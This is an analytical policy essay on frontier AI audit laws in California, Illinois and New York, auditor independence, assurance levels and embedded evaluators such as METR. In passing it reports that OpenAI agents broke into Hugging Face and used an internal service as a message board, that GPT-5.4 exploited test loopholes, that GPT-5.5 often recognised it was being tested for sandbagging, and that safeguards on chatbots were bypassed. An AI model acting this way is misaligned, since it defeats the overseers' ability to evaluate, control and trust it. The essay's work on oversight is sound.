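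The final law's rules on changing jobs are weaker than those in earlier drafts, which would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to join a developer afterwards may still hesitate to criticise it.

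California is therefore building a supervised auditing profession before requiring frontier developers to use it. This order may be sensible, since compulsory audits by incompetent firms could give people false confidence. It also means SB 53's duties may be in force for up to three years before the registry opens.

### The case for "trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes the best case for starting with transparency. It argues that if policymakers write detailed rules too early, they may lock in methods that don't work, but if they wait for certainty, the public may suffer serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management, and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better laws. SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois.

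The argument depends on whether the state can verify what companies disclose. The Carnegie writers describe SB 53 as giving government bodies power to check the industry's claims, but the law's text gives the Office of Emergency Services little power beyond receiving and reviewing reports. The office has no stated right to inspect a company or see the evidence behind a summary. The attorney general can use subpoenas, but usually needs some reason to start an investigation, and an outsider may have to provide it. The writers accept that SB 53 shouldn't be the final law, and that California needs stronger independent evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

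Gallagher argues that audits won't solve the problem while companies write the standards that auditors use. For example, she says an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because she thinks the company designed it to be easy to follow. She contrasts this with financial auditing in the United States, where an independent board writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so public companies can't choose their own definition of profit.

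Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that officials can't yet write good technical standards because the technology is changing too fast. Gallagher thinks he is probably right about officials, but wants somebody other than the audited companies to write the standards. She cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out the methods. SB 813 is similar in some ways, but it sets no required outcomes and lets companies choose not to take part.

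Her objection applies less fully to Illinois, where the auditor must assess a company's internal controls even if its framework hardly mentions them. SaferAI gave seven of twelve frameworks a score of zero on internal audit, so these assessments could reveal weaknesses that companies have never written down. But she is right about danger thresholds and safeguards, because an auditor can't show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate" any more easily than a watchdog can.

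### What would an auditor see?

The most detailed proposal for audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper calls for auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm without ever being released to the public. Depending on the audit, they might look inside models, read training and governance records, check how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff.

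Audits differ in how much they can prove, so the proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Can it be done now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence and fewer of the company's own statements, covering risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
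| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

These levels would help readers interpret a favourable audit. At AAL-1, "we found no breach" may mean only that the company's documents were consistent. An auditor would need AAL-4, which nobody can provide yet, to conclude that the company hadn't hidden anything important. The Illinois law gives auditors broad access but doesn't specify a level, so two companies could publish favourable audits that offer very different amounts of assurance.

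Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its models and software. They want each conclusion to state its conditions and to lapse when they no longer hold. A yearly audit in Illinois could miss such changes. An auditor who finished in June 2026 would have approved OpenAI's controls shortly before the agents broke into Hugging Face, unless the auditor had found and understood the earlier warnings.

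Some of the authors work for organisations that could gain funding and influence if audits became compulsory. Brundage and four others work for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, and other authors belong to METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models. They know the practical problems better than most people do. To their credit, they also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

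### METR's reviews and the embedded evaluators

METR's work is the closest existing thing to a frontier AI audit. METR tests models and reviews developers' risk assessments, and it ran wider risk assessment exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026. It lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which people can download and test without the developers' permission. METR has published almost no evaluations of closed models done without their developers' help.

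Access to non-public evidence can change a conclusion. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it knew that high scores might stop its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring, but Apollo could also read its reasoning. In 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised it was being tested for alignment. Someone who saw only the answers would have been too confident in the result.

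Test results also depend on human judgement. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when reviewers excluded successes the model achieved by exploiting loopholes in the tests.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By the end of October, METR's team had started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI had run its pilot with METR and Redwood Research. These arrangements could come close to AAL-2, because evaluators who stay inside a company can see problems develop and ask staff about them. For example, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI in June might have asked why agents were using an internal service as a message board.

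METR still has to take Anthropic's word for any claim that depends on material its staff can't see, such as the models' architecture. For instance, they couldn't fully check whether a change in architecture had made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The redactions METR reported at OpenAI also leave readers with less information than the evaluators had.

METR also wants developers to help show whether their training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment, whether their internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up their own research. It thinks these are the questions on which the public most needs evidence. Having an employee's access makes them easier to study, but no established test can settle them.

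Embedded evaluators have more continuous access than an Illinois auditor is likely to get, but no legal right to it. If a developer dislikes their conclusions, it can end the arrangement and accept some bad publicity. The Illinois law requires an audit but lets the company replace the auditor each year.

### Can a company choose and pay its own auditor?

The Illinois law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's results. SB 813 has a similar rule on payment. These rules prevent the crudest form of influence, but the auditor still wants to be hired again.

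In a hypothetical example, an audit pays $2 million, and a satisfied company has a 90% chance of rehiring its auditor each year. The auditor can expect nine more years of work on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1), worth $18 million. If a critical report cuts the chance to 60%, the auditor can expect only 1.5 more years (0.6 ÷ 0.4), worth $3 million. An honest but critical report would cost the auditor $15 million in expected future fees, even if the company had paid this year's fee in full. The incentive to soften criticism would exist in any market where the audited company chooses its auditor.

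Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Along the lines of New York's funding rule, the state could charge developers for audits and choose the auditors itself. Auditors would then depend on the state instead, and officials have their own biases, but a developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

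Developers can also influence audits by recommending test methods. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to bring out its models' full abilities, and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. This guidance is useful if it keeps evaluators from underestimating a model. But evaluators should be free to add methods OpenAI hasn't suggested, because attackers won't limit themselves to its guidance.

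### Are there enough auditors?

Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. There may not be many such experts. If the law covered eight developers and each audit needed ten specialists for three months, the audits would take 20 person-years of work each year. METR has 25 technical staff, most of whom already have other research to do.

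Accounting firms could supply more auditors. AB 1405 accepts licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards, and these firms know how to test internal controls and protect confidential records. They know less about how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations work together when none has all the necessary skills.

An auditor who can afford only a small test might also conclude that a dangerous model is safe. OpenAI reports that in one hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, letting a model process 100 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest token budget.

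Supervising the auditors costs money too. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), California's agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. METR's total spending in 2024 was within that range.

Confidentiality is easier to manage than the shortage of experts. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises, and lets developers restrict copying or even note-taking. These limits protect legitimate secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare thousands of records or defend a disputed finding. Developers should have to justify such limits, and auditors should publish any that affected their conclusions.

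### Which failures would still need uninvited outsiders?

The American laws focus on catastrophic risks, so they don't cover most ordinary harms. An Illinois auditor would not have to investigate unwanted videos of real people, a chatbot that flatters users in distress, or slightly wrong medical advice given to thousands of patients. Families, doctors, reporters and academics will probably notice these harms first.

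Smaller developers will also get less attention. A company with less than $500 million in revenue can train a frontier model without having to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and people may cause as much harm with its model as with a large company's.

Released models will still need public testing. An auditor may spend a few months on a developer's safeguards, while attackers have as long as they like and work in every language. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four chatbots despite the companies' earlier testing. Jailbreakers and academic testers will keep finding flaws that a small professional team did not think to look for.

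Victims may also notice break-ins before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. Neither a yearly audit nor a 72-hour deadline would have alerted the company on the day of the break-in. Faster monitoring by developers would help more, but organisations will still need to watch their own systems.

Auditors who work from a company's framework have little reason to ask why it dropped a promise last year. Illinois requires the company to publish its justification for a material change, but nobody has to judge whether that justification is good. Watchdogs such as The Midas Project will still have to compare the old promises with the new ones. They will also have audit reports to read, and may find that some auditors approved things they should have questioned.
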